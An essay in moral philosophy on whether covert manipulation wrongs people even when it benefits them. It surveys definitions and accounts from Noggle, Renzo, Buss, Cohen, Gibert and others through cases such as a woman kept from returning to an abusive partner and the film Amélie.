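# Whether covert manipulation wrongs people even when it serves their interests

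## What covert manipulation is, and what it means to wrong someone without harming them

In moral philosophy, manipulation is influence on what someone thinks, feels or does that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. People often use it selfishly, but they also use it to help. Suppose a man's sister would love a certain job but is too unsure of herself to apply. Encouragement only makes her more nervous, so he falsely tells her that someone at the firm has been asking whether she will apply. She applies, gets the job, is happy in it and never learns that he lied. Few philosophers think this good outcome settles whether he treated her properly. They disagree about what exactly she could complain of, partly because they disagree about what manipulation is.

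### Neither persuasion nor coercion

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, distinguishes manipulation from coercion and persuasion by imagining two people who both want Valerie's money. Cody threatens to kill her unless she hands it over. Rick, who works for a charity, gives her what he takes to be moral reasons to help people in need. Cody is trying to coerce her and Rick is trying to persuade her, but neither is manipulating her. Both have to act openly because, as Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation*, persuaders and coercers need the target to see a reason for acting, so a threat that Valerie failed to notice would not help Cody get the money.

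Many other methods fall between these two. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle imagines Irving, who has run out of reasons to give Tonya for doing what he wants. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgment until she relies on his. People commonly call all of these manipulation.

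They do not call everything in the gap manipulation, though. Todd's example is Jones, who wears cologne on a date, hoping to create an attraction that does not come from reflecting on reasons. Hardly anybody would accuse him of manipulation. Todd suggests two explanations: people who go on dates know that this sort of thing happens and accept it, and Jones is not using any special knowledge of his date's mind. The brother's lie differs on both counts, because his sister has not agreed to this kind of influence and he built the lie around her particular insecurity.

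### Three families of definition

Noggle groups accounts of what manipulative methods have in common into three rough families. One holds that manipulators bypass reason. The textbook example is the popular story of subliminal advertising, in which a cinema flashes "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice and the audience buys Coke without thinking about it. (Real subliminal messages almost certainly have nothing like this power.) Hardly anything Irving might do to Tonya bypasses reason this completely, since she keeps thinking about her choice throughout. But counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include too much, such as showing someone a graphic photograph of a smoker's lungs or wearing a smart suit to an interview.

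Jongepier and Klenk take another counterexample from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician discovers that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office, though she cares nothing about it herself. The voters have reasoned well, but she still seems to have manipulated them.

Some recent writers therefore prefer to describe manipulators as undermining reason. According to Massimo Renzo, manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them either fail to do what they have reason to do or do the right thing for the wrong reason. This describes the sister fairly well, since she has good reasons to apply but is moved by an enquiry that nobody made. Writers who take this view still need to say which reasons they mean, because the reasons a person is aware of can differ from the reasons there really are, and moral reasons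 can differ from self-interested ones.

Another family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people believe they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation. On this view, a manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting, as Shakespeare's Iago does when he feeds Othello misleading hints about his wife and then works on the resulting jealousy.

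For Noggle, the ideal that counts is the manipulator's own, just as whether someone is lying depends on whether they believe what they assert. Oddly, this means that a psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs about what to do is not manipulating the patient. Noggle calls this counselling. Much other help by non-rational means would also not count as manipulation, so long as the helper was sincerely pushing towards what he took to be the ideal. The brother was still manipulating, because he planted a belief that he knew to be false.

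Peer pressure is the standard difficulty for accounts that treat manipulation as trickery. Teenagers can push a friend to smoke without misleading him, because he may be right that they will think less of him if he refuses.

The remaining group of accounts is based on pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient turns down a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course. He could refuse it without great difficulty, but that would be awkward, so he accepts it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The idea of pressure covers nagging and sulking well but misses Iago, who leads Othello to the wrong conclusion by leaving a handkerchief where it will mislead him, without pressing him to do anything. Most writers on pressure claim only that it is one form of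 manipulation among several.

Joel Rudinow joined the accounts with an "or" in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers far more of the examples but doesn't explain why a single word should apply to both halves. Noggle has since proposed that the common element is a mistake, since tricked people adopt a faulty belief or feeling and pressured people give in against their own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, doubts that any set of conditions can define manipulation and treats it as a cluster of features that cases share to varying degrees. If Cohen is right that no feature is common to every case, then, as Jongepier and Klenk point out, there can be no single moral reason against every case. It would then be safer to ask about one kind of manipulation at a time.

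### Hidden influence, and the trouble with nagging

Hidden manipulation is the kind that matters most for people who never learn what happened to them. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in the way they decide. The paper is about companies and political campaigns that use personal data to target people online, but the definition is meant to apply generally. An influence is covert if its targets are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it, even if they tried to work out what was affecting their choice. The weak points may be common to nearly everyone, such as the tendency to do what others are doing, or particular to one person, such as a sister's fear of not being wanted.

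Lying is only one way to manipulate someone. A manipulator can also frame true information to suggest a particular conclusion, or covertly exploit an emotion. Susser and colleagues think people who discover they were manipulated feel "played" because they thought they understood their own motives and were wrong.

Nagging is a problem for this definition if it is meant to cover all manipulation. A teenager who asks for a new phone eleven times in a day hides neither what he is doing nor what he wants, yet his parent may still give in. People can also recognise a guilt trip, feel guilty anyway and act on that guilt.

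Susser and colleagues reply that apparent cases of open manipulation are usually failed attempts at hidden manipulation, and that once the target notices an influence, it becomes one more thing to take into account. Jongepier and Klenk mention another defence, which reclassifies the awkward cases as mild coercion. Neither reply handles the teenager's case well, because he never tried to hide anything and his parent is still able to refuse. A third defence says that the manipulator's intentions must be hidden, but it fails on the same example because everyone in the house knows what the boy wants.

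So some manipulation is open, but covert manipulation is morally distinctive because its target cannot respond to it. The parent can tell the teenager to stop, whereas the sister cannot object to her brother's lie, ask his reasons or make allowances for it, because she does not know he is lying.

### Wronging and harming

Harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, while wronging them means failing to give them the treatment one owes them, so that they in particular have a complaint. The two often occur together and are easy to confuse.

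The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives an example of wronging someone without harming them. A stranger lets himself into a house while the owner is at work, naps in her bed, damages nothing and leaves. She never learns of it. She is no worse off in any way she could name, yet he has wronged her, because the house was hers and he did not ask. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Ripstein argues that anyone who takes seriously John Stuart Mill's remark that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds should give up Mill's harm principle, which lets society interfere with people only to prevent harm to others. People can also be harmed without being wronged, as when a better baker opens across the street and takes half the old baker's customers, who had every right to leave.

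Benefiting someone does not automatically cancel a wrong. If the trespassing stranger had fixed a dripping tap on his way out, the owner would be slightly better off, but her complaint would still stand. The brother's lie may be different, though. A house has clear boundaries that nobody crosses by accident, whereas people affect one another's decisions all the time without asking, and could hardly live together otherwise.

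Susser and colleagues write that even purely beneficent manipulation is harmful. Their example is a well-meaning manipulator who gets a man to eat better, exercise and work hard. The man ends up healthier and perhaps richer, but he no longer understands why he lives as he does. The manipulation damages the way he decides, not how things turn out for him. This is closer to a wrong than to a harm, if harming someone means leaving him worse off overall. Someone who counts self-understanding as part of a good life could say that he has lost something but still come out better off. Susser and colleagues don't conclude that manipulation is always wrong, and allow that it may be justified when someone's life is in immediate danger and nothing else will work.

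### Absolute, presumptive and pro tanto wrongs

That last concession depends on a distinction between grades of wrongness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates it by changing the story of Irving and Tonya. Tonya has now hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who can manipulate her into revealing its location.

If manipulation is absolutely wrong, Irving must not do it, whatever happens to the city. Very few philosophers accept this, for much the same reason that few accept Kant's view that one may never lie. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, there is always a moral reason against it, but other considerations can outweigh that reason, and here the lives at stake plainly do. If manipulation is only presumptively wrong (the usual term is "prima facie"), some situations cancel the presumption altogether, and Irving then does nothing wrong that needs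 to be outweighed.

The last two views differ in substance, although they lead to the same verdict on the bomb. Suppose that Irving could get the location just as quickly by asking an honest question. Someone who thinks manipulation is pro tanto wrong will say that he ought to prefer the honest question, while someone who thinks the presumption has lapsed will see no reason to prefer either method.

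The philosopher Marcia Baron combines the two views. She holds that manipulation is not wrong in some settings, as when a footballer feints or a playwright works on an audience's feelings. Elsewhere it is pro tanto wrong, though the wrong can be outweighed. This seems the most sensible position, although Cohen rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He points out that much of ordinary social life depends on small non-rational influences, such as putting a nervous guest at ease. But his definition of manipulation is broad enough to include this example. People who define the word more narrowly can agree that there is nothing wrong with putting the guest at ease and still think that Iago wrongs Othello by manipulating him.

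In the brother's case, the grades separate whether he did right, all things considered, from whether anything about what he did needed justifying to his sister. Someone could think that he was right to lie, given how much she gained, and also that she would be entitled to an apology.

### Ordinary and global manipulation

The manipulation discussed so far is what philosophers call ordinary manipulation, the kind that happens in families, shops and elections. It can work without changing the target's beliefs. In Rudinow's example, a man who wants a hospital bed fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal. The psychiatrist on duty sees through the act, but her hospital's rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. The man manipulates the officer by creating a false belief and the psychiatrist by arranging her situation.

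Writers on free will use "manipulation" for something far more drastic. Noggle's entry calls it global manipulation, which means programming or reprogramming all or most of a person's mental states, typically by brain engineering, supernatural means or total indoctrination. Todd describes neuroscientists who secretly put a chip in Jones's brain and give him desires by remote control. The case is a problem for Harry Frankfurt's theory that, roughly, people act freely when they act on desires they want to have. The neuroscientists can install both a desire to rob a shop and a wish to have that desire. Frankfurt's theory then implies that Jones robs the shop freely, which strikes many people as wrong. Some philosophers go further and argue that if the past and the laws of nature fix everything anybody does, we are all in Jones's position, with genes and upbringing in place of the neuroscientists.

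That debate is about whether Jones is free and whether he deserves blame for the robbery, not about what the neuroscientists owe him. One can hold that they wronged him without first settling whether he has free will. Few philosophers have explored how the two kinds of manipulation are related. The brother's manipulation is clearly at the ordinary end, since he changed one belief and left his sister's character alone. It is less clear where a long series of small influences would fall if together they shaped most of what a person came to want.

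### The idealised case

Real manipulators misjudge what is good for people, get caught, and become more willing to manipulate again. Any of these would be reason enough to disapprove of the brother, so the usual way to test whether hidden help is wrong in itself is to assume them away. Suppose he knows for certain that the lie will work, that the job will make his sister's life better than it would otherwise be, and that she will never find out. Suppose too that no other candidate loses by it and that he will be no more willing to lie next time. Does she still have a complaint against him?

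If she does, it cannot rest on how things turned out or on how they might have. Jongepier and Klenk report doubts about whether people's intuitions about such cases are reliable, or even shared outside the rich and educated societies that most of the philosophers come from. A simpler worry is that people asked to imagine a perfectly safe lie may still react to the ordinary unsafe kind. The case is still useful because rival accounts of the wrong imply different answers.

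People who think that only harm and the risk of harm count against beneficial manipulation must say that she has no complaint. Others appeal to autonomy, which means governing one's own life by one's own values and judgment. They say that he interfered with a decision that was hers to make. Klenk and Hancock, however, argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. A third answer is that he failed to respect her, because he operated her like a device when he could have reasoned with her. Other philosophers say that he infringed a right of hers, and that he would not have wronged her if she had no such right.

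## Friends who trick a woman out of returning to an abusive partner

In a case from Robert Noggle, friends trick a woman into keeping to a decision she has already made, whereas the brother lied to get his sister something she had not yet decided to try for. Amy has just left a man who abused her but was never unfaithful. In a moment of weakness, she feels like going back. Her friends use Iago's methods to make her believe, falsely, that he was also cheating on her. She is outraged and stays away from him.

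Noggle told this story in a 2018 essay for general readers. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a less detailed version, in which Irving uses an unspecified manipulative tactic to keep Tonya from returning to her abuser. Noggle finds it plausible that Irving does nothing wrong on balance, and also that Irving would have done better to help her honestly. An account of what is wrong with manipulation has to make sense of both judgments or give a reason for rejecting one of them.

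Amy's former partner also has a complaint, since her friends have slandered him, but it is separate from hers. We can also suppose, as in the idealised case, that the friends are right about what would have happened if she had gone back, and that she never finds out what they did.

### She is better off

If manipulation wrongs people only by harming them, then Amy's friends did not wrong her, because she gained from what they did.

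Harm explains much of what is wrong with manipulation in general. In the excerpt from his essay in ArtsJournal's *Is Manipulation The Dark Side Of Persuasion?* (2018), Noggle mentions cigarette advertisements that contribute to disease, phishing scams, political manipulation that divides people, and manipulative tactics that help keep abusive relationships going. But hardly anybody defends the view that only harm counts. People still argue about whether a cafeteria manager manipulates customers by putting healthy food at eye level, even after someone points out that the customers benefit.

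Suppose the friends could have kept Amy away just as reliably by spending the evening with her and talking about what he did to her. She ends up safe either way, so if harm is all that matters, the friends have no reason, for Amy's sake, to prefer talking with her honestly to inventing an affair. Most people think the friends do have a strong reason, for her sake, to prefer the honest conversation.

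A defender of the harm account could say that the honest evening is better for Amy, because she would be safe and also know the truth about her own past. That gives the friends a reason to be honest, but it doesn't give Amy grounds for complaint if they lie. Someone who gives a friend a good present has not wronged that friend, even if the giver could have afforded a better one.

Another defence appeals to the risk view, on which hidden help is objectionable only because it may fail, be abused or do damage later. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives one such argument alongside a Kantian one. The argument is that manipulators replace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake with the choices of outsiders, who probably lack important information that those people have. In a real case, Amy's friends should take this seriously. They may not know that she is thinking of going back for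 money, or because she is afraid of what he will do if she stays away. She might also confront him about the affair, which could be dangerous.

These are good reasons for friends to be very reluctant to lie. But they no longer apply if the friends know enough and the plan is certain to work, and many people would still be uneasy about the trick in that case. Defenders of the risk view can attribute this remaining unease to habit, but that explanation is less convincing because people can point to other things Amy might object to.

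### A decision she had already made

Amy might object to how her friends influenced her, regardless of the outcome. The best-known statement of this idea is in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom*. Raz says that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This seems at first to fit Amy's case well. Her friends did not take her phone away or threaten to drop her if she went back. She could have returned any evening, but they gave her a false belief so that she would not want to.

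However, the trick protected a decision that was Amy's own. She had left him after thinking about it, for reasons she accepted. Going back in a weak moment would have been a failure of autonomy, and her friends prevented it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a milder example with the same structure, in which a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that opens new careers to her and makes her better at reflecting on her life.

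Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a close medical parallel. A severely depressed patient struggles to make the decision that her own considered judgment supports. Her doctor knows that people react differently to a 90% chance of surviving a treatment than to a 10% chance of dying from it, though the two are equivalent, so he chooses the wording that will get her to make that decision. Gorin says the wording works as a kind of proxy for the rational capacities that her depression has weakened.

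Amy's case is more complicated than the patient's because her friends helped her to act on her judgment by corrupting her beliefs, whereas the doctor need not tell his patient anything false. Gorin's rational capacities include both the ability to check and revise one's beliefs and the ability to act on one's judgment of what one has most reason to do, so the trick was good for one part of Amy's autonomy and bad for another.

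Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy could say that the trick was not wrong, since it served Amy's autonomy. This response has the same problem as the harm account, because it gives the friends no reason to prefer an honest method. Another response, which Noggle thinks more plausible, is that the trick briefly undermined Amy's autonomy but served it overall. On this view, an honest method would have been better because it would have avoided the short-term damage, but if the friends had no honest method, they were right to trick her because of the overall gain.

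This is a reasonable reply, but "a short time" is probably not accurate.

Amy will still believe in an affair that never happened after the temptation to return has passed, and she may tell a later partner about it. Some people also reject the reply in principle, because they think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to increase it. If what matters is that Amy runs her own life, friends who act to maximise her total autonomy over the years are already running part of it for her.

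The reply also depends on Amy's state of mind that evening. If longing had overpowered her judgment, she was hardly governing herself, so her friends had little self-government to interrupt. If she was seriously reconsidering, perhaps because her partner had started treatment, then her decision to leave was no longer settled and her friends overrode her. The reply is strongest on a reading between these two, in which Amy was about to act against her own judgment but could still have talked herself out of it, and her friends did not give her the chance.

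LSE's *Identity Threat*, an essay on paternalism, offers a way to judge how serious the friends' trick was. Paternalism means interfering with people, or acting for them without their agreement, for their own good. According to the essay, people have less reason to resent interference with their choice of means than interference with their ability to recognise an option as worth considering. Anyone who shares a goal has reason to pursue it efficiently, so a person's choice of means has little to do with who she is. The options she takes seriously are much more closely tied to who she is.

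The friends invented the affair so that Amy would stop thinking of reconciliation as a possibility. On this ranking, that is a more serious kind of interference than supplying a means to her own goal of staying away, which is how the friends could defend what they did. Reconciliation may not have deserved her attention, but she could have reached that conclusion herself from what she already knew about her partner.

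### Buss's argument that she still chose for herself

In *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), Sarah Buss argues that when people have a duty not to manipulate or deceive one another, that duty has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy".

The first is that manipulators do not take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually rely on it. Amy considered what she believed about her former partner and decided not to go back. Her information was bad, but people often make their own choices using bad information, as when someone plans a journey from a misprinted timetable and misses her train.

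In the second part, Buss answers people who say that an autonomous person would never agree to being manipulated, so manipulators always act against her will. Buss replies that manipulation and deception are common in human relationships and often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves much manipulation and may even need it. Someone who hides how eager she is after a first date is at least managing the other person's impression of her. An autonomous person who wanted to fall in love would not want everyone to stop doing such things.

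Defenders of autonomy can answer the first part by saying that autonomy requires more than the ability to choose. False beliefs leave people's values and powers of reasoning intact but make it harder for them to achieve the ends they have chosen, which seems to reduce some form of autonomy. This reply works in most cases. Othello, for example, wants a faithful wife and has one, but kills her because Iago has convinced him she is unfaithful. But the reply fails for Amy if her end was simply to stay away, because the false belief helped her do that.

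The reply works better if Amy also cared about why she stayed away. Chipp-Miller and Davia (2026), in *Expressive Action, Meaning, and a New Threat to Deliberative Autonomy*, argue that many actions express something because of the reasons behind them. People make their lives meaningful partly by controlling what their actions express, and well-meaning interventions can take away opportunities to do so. By staying away, Amy could have shown that she would not live with a man who abused her. Her friends made it a response to infidelity instead. She could reasonably mind that loss, even though her life looks the same from the outside.

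Defenders can reply to the second part that the manipulation autonomous people welcome is not the wrongful kind. People who go on dates know roughly what to expect, such as Jones's cologne, but Amy had no reason to expect her friends to invent part of her past.

Buss could answer that Amy might still be glad of it. Patricia Greenspan describes cases in which someone manipulates people towards an end they do not at first share. They would share it if they saw the whole picture, but showing them the picture beforehand would have destroyed their motivation. For example, a lecturer might hide the problems of her subject behind uncritical enthusiasm so that beginners will take it up, or someone might cheer up a depressed friend by pointing out the good parts of her life. Greenspan thinks the people manipulated may even acknowledge afterwards that they share the end.

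If Amy later thanked her friends, that would be good evidence that they had judged her interests correctly, but weaker evidence that they had not wronged her. People can be grateful for an outcome and still resent how it came about. She might also forgive her friends, which would make sense only if they had wronged her.

Buss's first argument succeeds against anyone who takes autonomy to mean only making one's own choices. An autonomy account can explain what was wrong with the trick only if autonomy also includes some control over the reasons one acts on. Such an account is close to the idea that the friends failed to respect Amy as someone who acts for reasons.

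### Using someone for her own good

The usual source for that idea is Kant, who held that one must treat the humanity in every person always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant, roughly, the capacity to set ends for oneself and act for reasons. Everyone uses other people as means. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, for example, which is fine because the driver has agreed to do the job and can quit. Using people is wrong when it means treating them as nothing more than tools.

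Claudia Mills made a similar point about manipulation in 1995. She wrote that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", and that a bad reason can serve them as well as a good one, or better. Amy's friends are a clear example. They had an excellent reason to give her, that the man had abused her, but they gave her a false one instead because they expected it to have more effect.

However, Kant's picture of a rational agent can seem very intellectual. If respecting Amy means giving her only dispassionate arguments, then friends who hug her, cry with her and remind her how frightened she used to be also fail to respect her, which is hard to believe. An account based on respect needs to allow such emotional appeals and still rule out the invented affair.

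Massimo Renzo's *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025) offers a way to do this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, his argument starts from practical agency, the capacity to respond to one's reasons for action. Manipulators rely on this capacity. They arrange things so that the target's own deliberation helps achieve their ends, and they also make her respond badly to her reasons. Renzo argues that they therefore use as a means the capacity that Kant thought central to a person's humanity.

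Unlike a pickpocket, a con man needs his victim to think hard about her savings and conclude that she should hand them over. On Renzo's view, this makes the con man's conduct a special way of using someone. The argument also allows for the tearful evening, since reminding Amy of her fear helps her respond to a reason she really has, whereas the story about the affair makes her do the right thing for the wrong reason.

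Renzo argues that if I manipulate you so that you achieve your goal, "I am still imposing my end on you," the end being that you achieve it. He says I make your happiness my end, but I do not treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue your ends. This is his answer to the objection that Amy's friends were not pursuing ends of their own, since she too wanted to be safe.

As it stands, this answer covers too many cases. Anyone who helps another person adopts that person's end in some sense. A neighbour who drives Amy to her sister's house that night also wants Amy to reach her goal, and nobody would say that the neighbour is imposing anything. So aiming at the target's success cannot be what makes an act a case of using her. Renzo's answer must rest mainly on the claim that the manipulator doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue that goal.

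Whether the friends left Amy free to decide depends partly on what they would have done if she had changed her mind. Suppose she had thought it over calmly and told them that she wanted to give her partner another chance. If they would have invented the affair anyway, they were committed to keeping her away from him whatever she wanted, and her agreement was a coincidence. It then seems fair to say that they used her reasoning to get what they wanted, even though they wanted it for her sake. If they would have argued with her openly and then accepted her decision, their goal depended on hers, and it is a stretch to say that they used her merely as a means.

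Even the second group of friends chose how she would keep to her decision. In Noggle's story, she did not ask them to do whatever it took, including lying, to stop her from going back. If she had asked for this on the day she left, most of the objection would disappear, because she would have chosen the method as well as the goal.

Renzo therefore seems right that friends can fail to respect someone while serving her own goal. But Kant's formula also requires treating people as ends, and this requirement fits what the more deferential friends did better than the word "using" does. The friends acted for Amy's good, but they did not treat how to deal with her temptation as her decision. On this reading, Renzo's account of paternalistic cases is close to the fuller account of autonomy that survives Buss's objections. Its advantage is that it does not depend on Amy having become less autonomous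 overall.

The disrespect came from people who loved Amy, which may matter. Fox (2019) argues that care and concern make paternalists less blameworthy when they impermissibly violate someone's autonomy, and asks why benevolent paternalism can still feel so insulting. Amy could still have a real complaint even if her friends are less to blame. The insult could be worse for her than for most people if the man she left had controlled her by managing what she believed.

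Other writers look at the friends' character or at the friendship. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in how, and how much, one tries to influence others. The opposite vice is to hold back when one should step in, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. Friends who watched Amy pack her bags and said nothing would have shown this second vice. Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a particular relationship. Some friends let each other meddle, and if Amy's friends had that understanding, her complaint would be weaker than it would be against a colleague or a doctor. But permission to meddle does not usually cover making up an affair.

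### Mistakes

Noggle's own explanation, the mistake account he defends in a 2025 book, is that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. Amy's friends caused her to believe something false about her former partner and to be angry about something that never happened, and both are mistakes.

But Amy was about to return to a dangerous man against her own better judgment, and Noggle counts acting against one's better judgment as a mistake too. Her friends replaced that serious mistake with a smaller one, her false belief in the affair. If manipulation is bad only because mistakes are bad, it is hard to see why her friends should have any regrets.

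*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* words Noggle's earlier definition so that manipulated attitudes conform less closely to the manipulator's own ideals than they otherwise would. This wording makes the problem more acute. By their own standards, the friends made Amy's belief and anger worse but her intentions better. If we judge her attitudes together, the friends may not have manipulated her, which cannot be right. Noggle can avoid this by treating belief, desire and emotion separately, so that making any one of them worse is enough for manipulation. That fixes the definition but leaves open why the improvement in her intentions doesn't cancel the badness of the manipulation.

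The natural answer is that Amy would have been responsible for the mistake of going back, whereas her friends were responsible for her mistaken belief in the affair. This is plausible, but it means that the badness of mistakes doesn't fully explain why the trick wrongs her. Shlomo Cohen has raised a related doubt about whether mistakes are bad in the way needed to explain the wrong of manipulation. People often experience manipulation as a violation, but nobody feels violated by her own misreading of a map, even if it does her more harm than a trick would have done.

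### Cohen's denial that manipulation is even typically bad

Cohen (2025) accepts that manipulation is often morally bad but denies that it is bad by nature. He writes that it is "not even typically bad", and thinks it seems typically bad only because people think of the most extreme examples.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation as such is not pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also finds it implausible to call manipulation bad in itself, because people need it in ordinary social life to get past psychological barriers and understand each other when rational persuasion would fail or make things worse.

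The first argument has a gap, because every case of manipulation might have some feature that makes it wrong even if no single feature is common to them all. Similarly, every crime breaks some law, but not all crimes break the same law.

To close the gap, Cohen needs examples with no wrong-making feature, but his critics can deny that those are manipulation, as they can with the nervous guest.

His second argument bears more directly on Amy. On the evening when she feels like going back, rational persuasion may well fail, and arguing with her might even push her towards her partner. But Cohen can still criticise her friends, because their trick involved deception. He can say that the question is whether this lie was justified, and that calling it manipulation adds nothing to the answer. Sophie Gibert similarly holds that wrongful manipulation always infringes some other right. This is a fair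 challenge to anyone who relies on the case, because the friends both lied to Amy and steered her without her knowledge, and people who feel uneasy may be reacting only to the lie.

### If the friends had told her only true things

Hugh Breakey describes a case in which nobody lies. Bob willingly joins an argument with Anna. She gives him accurate and relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes, but withholds other facts he would want to weigh. Breakey argues that Anna has rationally manipulated Bob, and that there are good reasons to think she wronged him by disrespecting his autonomy, even though he may seem to have no grounds for complaint if he finds out. Breakey adds that the same behaviour is not always wrong, and that it is especially hard to judge when it is unclear what someone in Anna's role should do.

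Amy's friends could have behaved like Anna, truthfully telling her about every cruel thing they saw him do but not mentioning that he had started treatment. She would have no false belief about an affair, and she would stay away because of the abuse. Renzo's account gives much less reason to object to this, since she would be doing the right thing for the right reason, although the friends would still have limited what she could consider. On Breakey's account, she may have nearly the same complaint as before.

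Gorin also thinks that people can manipulate others by giving them only good reasons, but his example depends on a bad motive. Jacques believes that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, gives him the most powerful arguments for atheism, hoping Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. James doesn't interfere with Jacques's reasoning, but uses it to get the inheritance. Amy's friends differ from James because they care about the reason they give her. If they manipulate her with true facts, it must be because of what they leave out.

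Whether the friends wrong Amy by leaving out the treatment probably depends on what she expects of them, as Breakey's remarks about roles suggest. People often go to friends for support, and a friend who takes Amy's side need not present the case for the man who abused her. But if Amy asks whether there is anything else she should know, not mentioning the treatment is much harder to defend. In that version, the friends can wrong her through hidden influence without lying, though the wrong seems smaller than in Noggle's original story.

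### What Amy could complain of

The accounts disagree about whether Amy has a complaint in the original story, and even those that give her one disagree about its content.

| Where the wrong is supposed to lie | Does Amy have a complaint? | What is it about? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | No, because she is better off | Nothing, or on the risk view the chance her friends took with her safety |
| Loss of the ability to choose | No, because she still chose | Nothing |
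| Loss of control over her own reasons | Yes | Her friends changed why she stayed away |
| Misuse of her agency (Renzo) | Yes | Her friends fixed the result and used her reasoning to get it |
| Mistakes (Noggle) | Yes, though a greater mistake was avoided | Her friends gave her a false belief and misplaced anger |
| Features of the particular case (Cohen) | Possibly | Her friends lied to her |
| Withholding relevant facts (Breakey) | Yes, and she might have one even without the lie | Her friends controlled what she could take into account |

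Nearly everyone who thinks Amy has a complaint can still say that her friends were right to act if nothing honest would have kept her safe. Their differences over what the wrong was matter more for what the friends should do afterwards. If the wrong was giving her a false belief, they can put most of it right by telling her the truth once she is out of danger. If it was how they treated her, they would owe her the truth and also an apology for deciding for her how she would get through that evening.

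## Amélie: secret help that nobody asked for

Unlike Amy, who had decided for herself to leave, the people helped in Jean-Pierre Jeunet's film *Amélie* (2001) have mostly decided nothing, and they never asked for help. Amélie Poulain, a shy waitress in Montmartre, finds a tin of toys that a boy hid behind a tile in her bathroom about forty years earlier. She traces the boy, now a middle-aged man called Bretodeau, and leaves the tin in a phone box. She rings the phone as he walks past so that he will go in and find the tin. He weeps over it and resolves to get back in touch with his daughter. Amélie is so pleased that she sets out to improve other people's lives in secret.

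Amélie's widowed father never goes anywhere, so she takes his garden gnome and has a flight attendant send him photographs of it in front of foreign landmarks. She pairs off two people from her café, Georgette and Joseph, by telling each that the other is interested. She also forges a letter to Madeleine, the concierge of her building. Madeleine's husband ran off with another woman decades ago and died abroad, but she still grieves and rereads his love letters. Amélie takes the letters, photocopies them and pastes phrases from them into a new one, in which he regrets leaving her. She stains the paper with tea and adds a fake official note explaining that the letter went missing in an air crash. Madeleine believes it and is overjoyed.

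The film is charming, but this last scheme sounds less so when described plainly. Amélie secretly takes a lonely woman's private letters and forges one from her dead husband.

### The trick and the help

Madeleine could complain that Amélie deceived her, or that Amélie tried to fix her life without being asked. Other cases help separate these complaints.

Amélie tells Bretodeau nothing false. The ringing phone leads him to something that really is his. He credits a guardian angel, and she lets him think so, but it is hard to see what he could hold against her. If secret, unrequested help always wronged the person helped, then anonymously paying a stranger's hospital bill would wrong the stranger.

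Deceiving Madeleine would be wrong whether or not Amélie meant to help her. If Amélie had forged the letter to win a bet, Madeleine would have a complaint even if the letter did her no harm. Help can also be objectionable when it involves no deceit. Suppose Madeleine had said she wanted to be left alone with her letters, and Amélie had openly arranged for a bereavement counsellor to call every Tuesday. Madeleine could fairly tell her to mind her own business.

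The gnome is harder to classify because the photographs are genuine, but Amélie's father has no idea who is sending them. LSE's essay on paternalism gives an example of the interference it ranks as worst, in which Tina tries to keep Ursula from even considering a college called Middling. Amélie does the reverse by getting her father to think seriously about travelling again, and she leaves him to decide whether to go. Adding an option seems much less intrusive than removing one, which may be why the gnome is funny. The forged letter differs because it changes what Madeleine believes her marriage was.

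### Gibert's argument that some other right must be at stake

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), the philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, nothing about manipulation itself explains why. In her introduction, available on the German social-science site Soziopolis (2023), she calls the standard position the Reasoning View, which holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, non-rationally influences or circumvents the target's practical reasoning. Someone who holds this view can explain what is wrong with manipulation without mentioning any other wrong.

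Gibert proposes a Reductive View instead. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) quotes her view that manipulation is wrong if, only if, and because it influences someone's practical reasoning, other than by providing additional reasons, in a way that infringes one of their other rights against interference. People sometimes call these autonomy rights, but Gibert does not mean rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. In Ripstein's example, a stranger who naps in someone's bed infringes the owner's right to keep him out without affecting the owner's reasoning.

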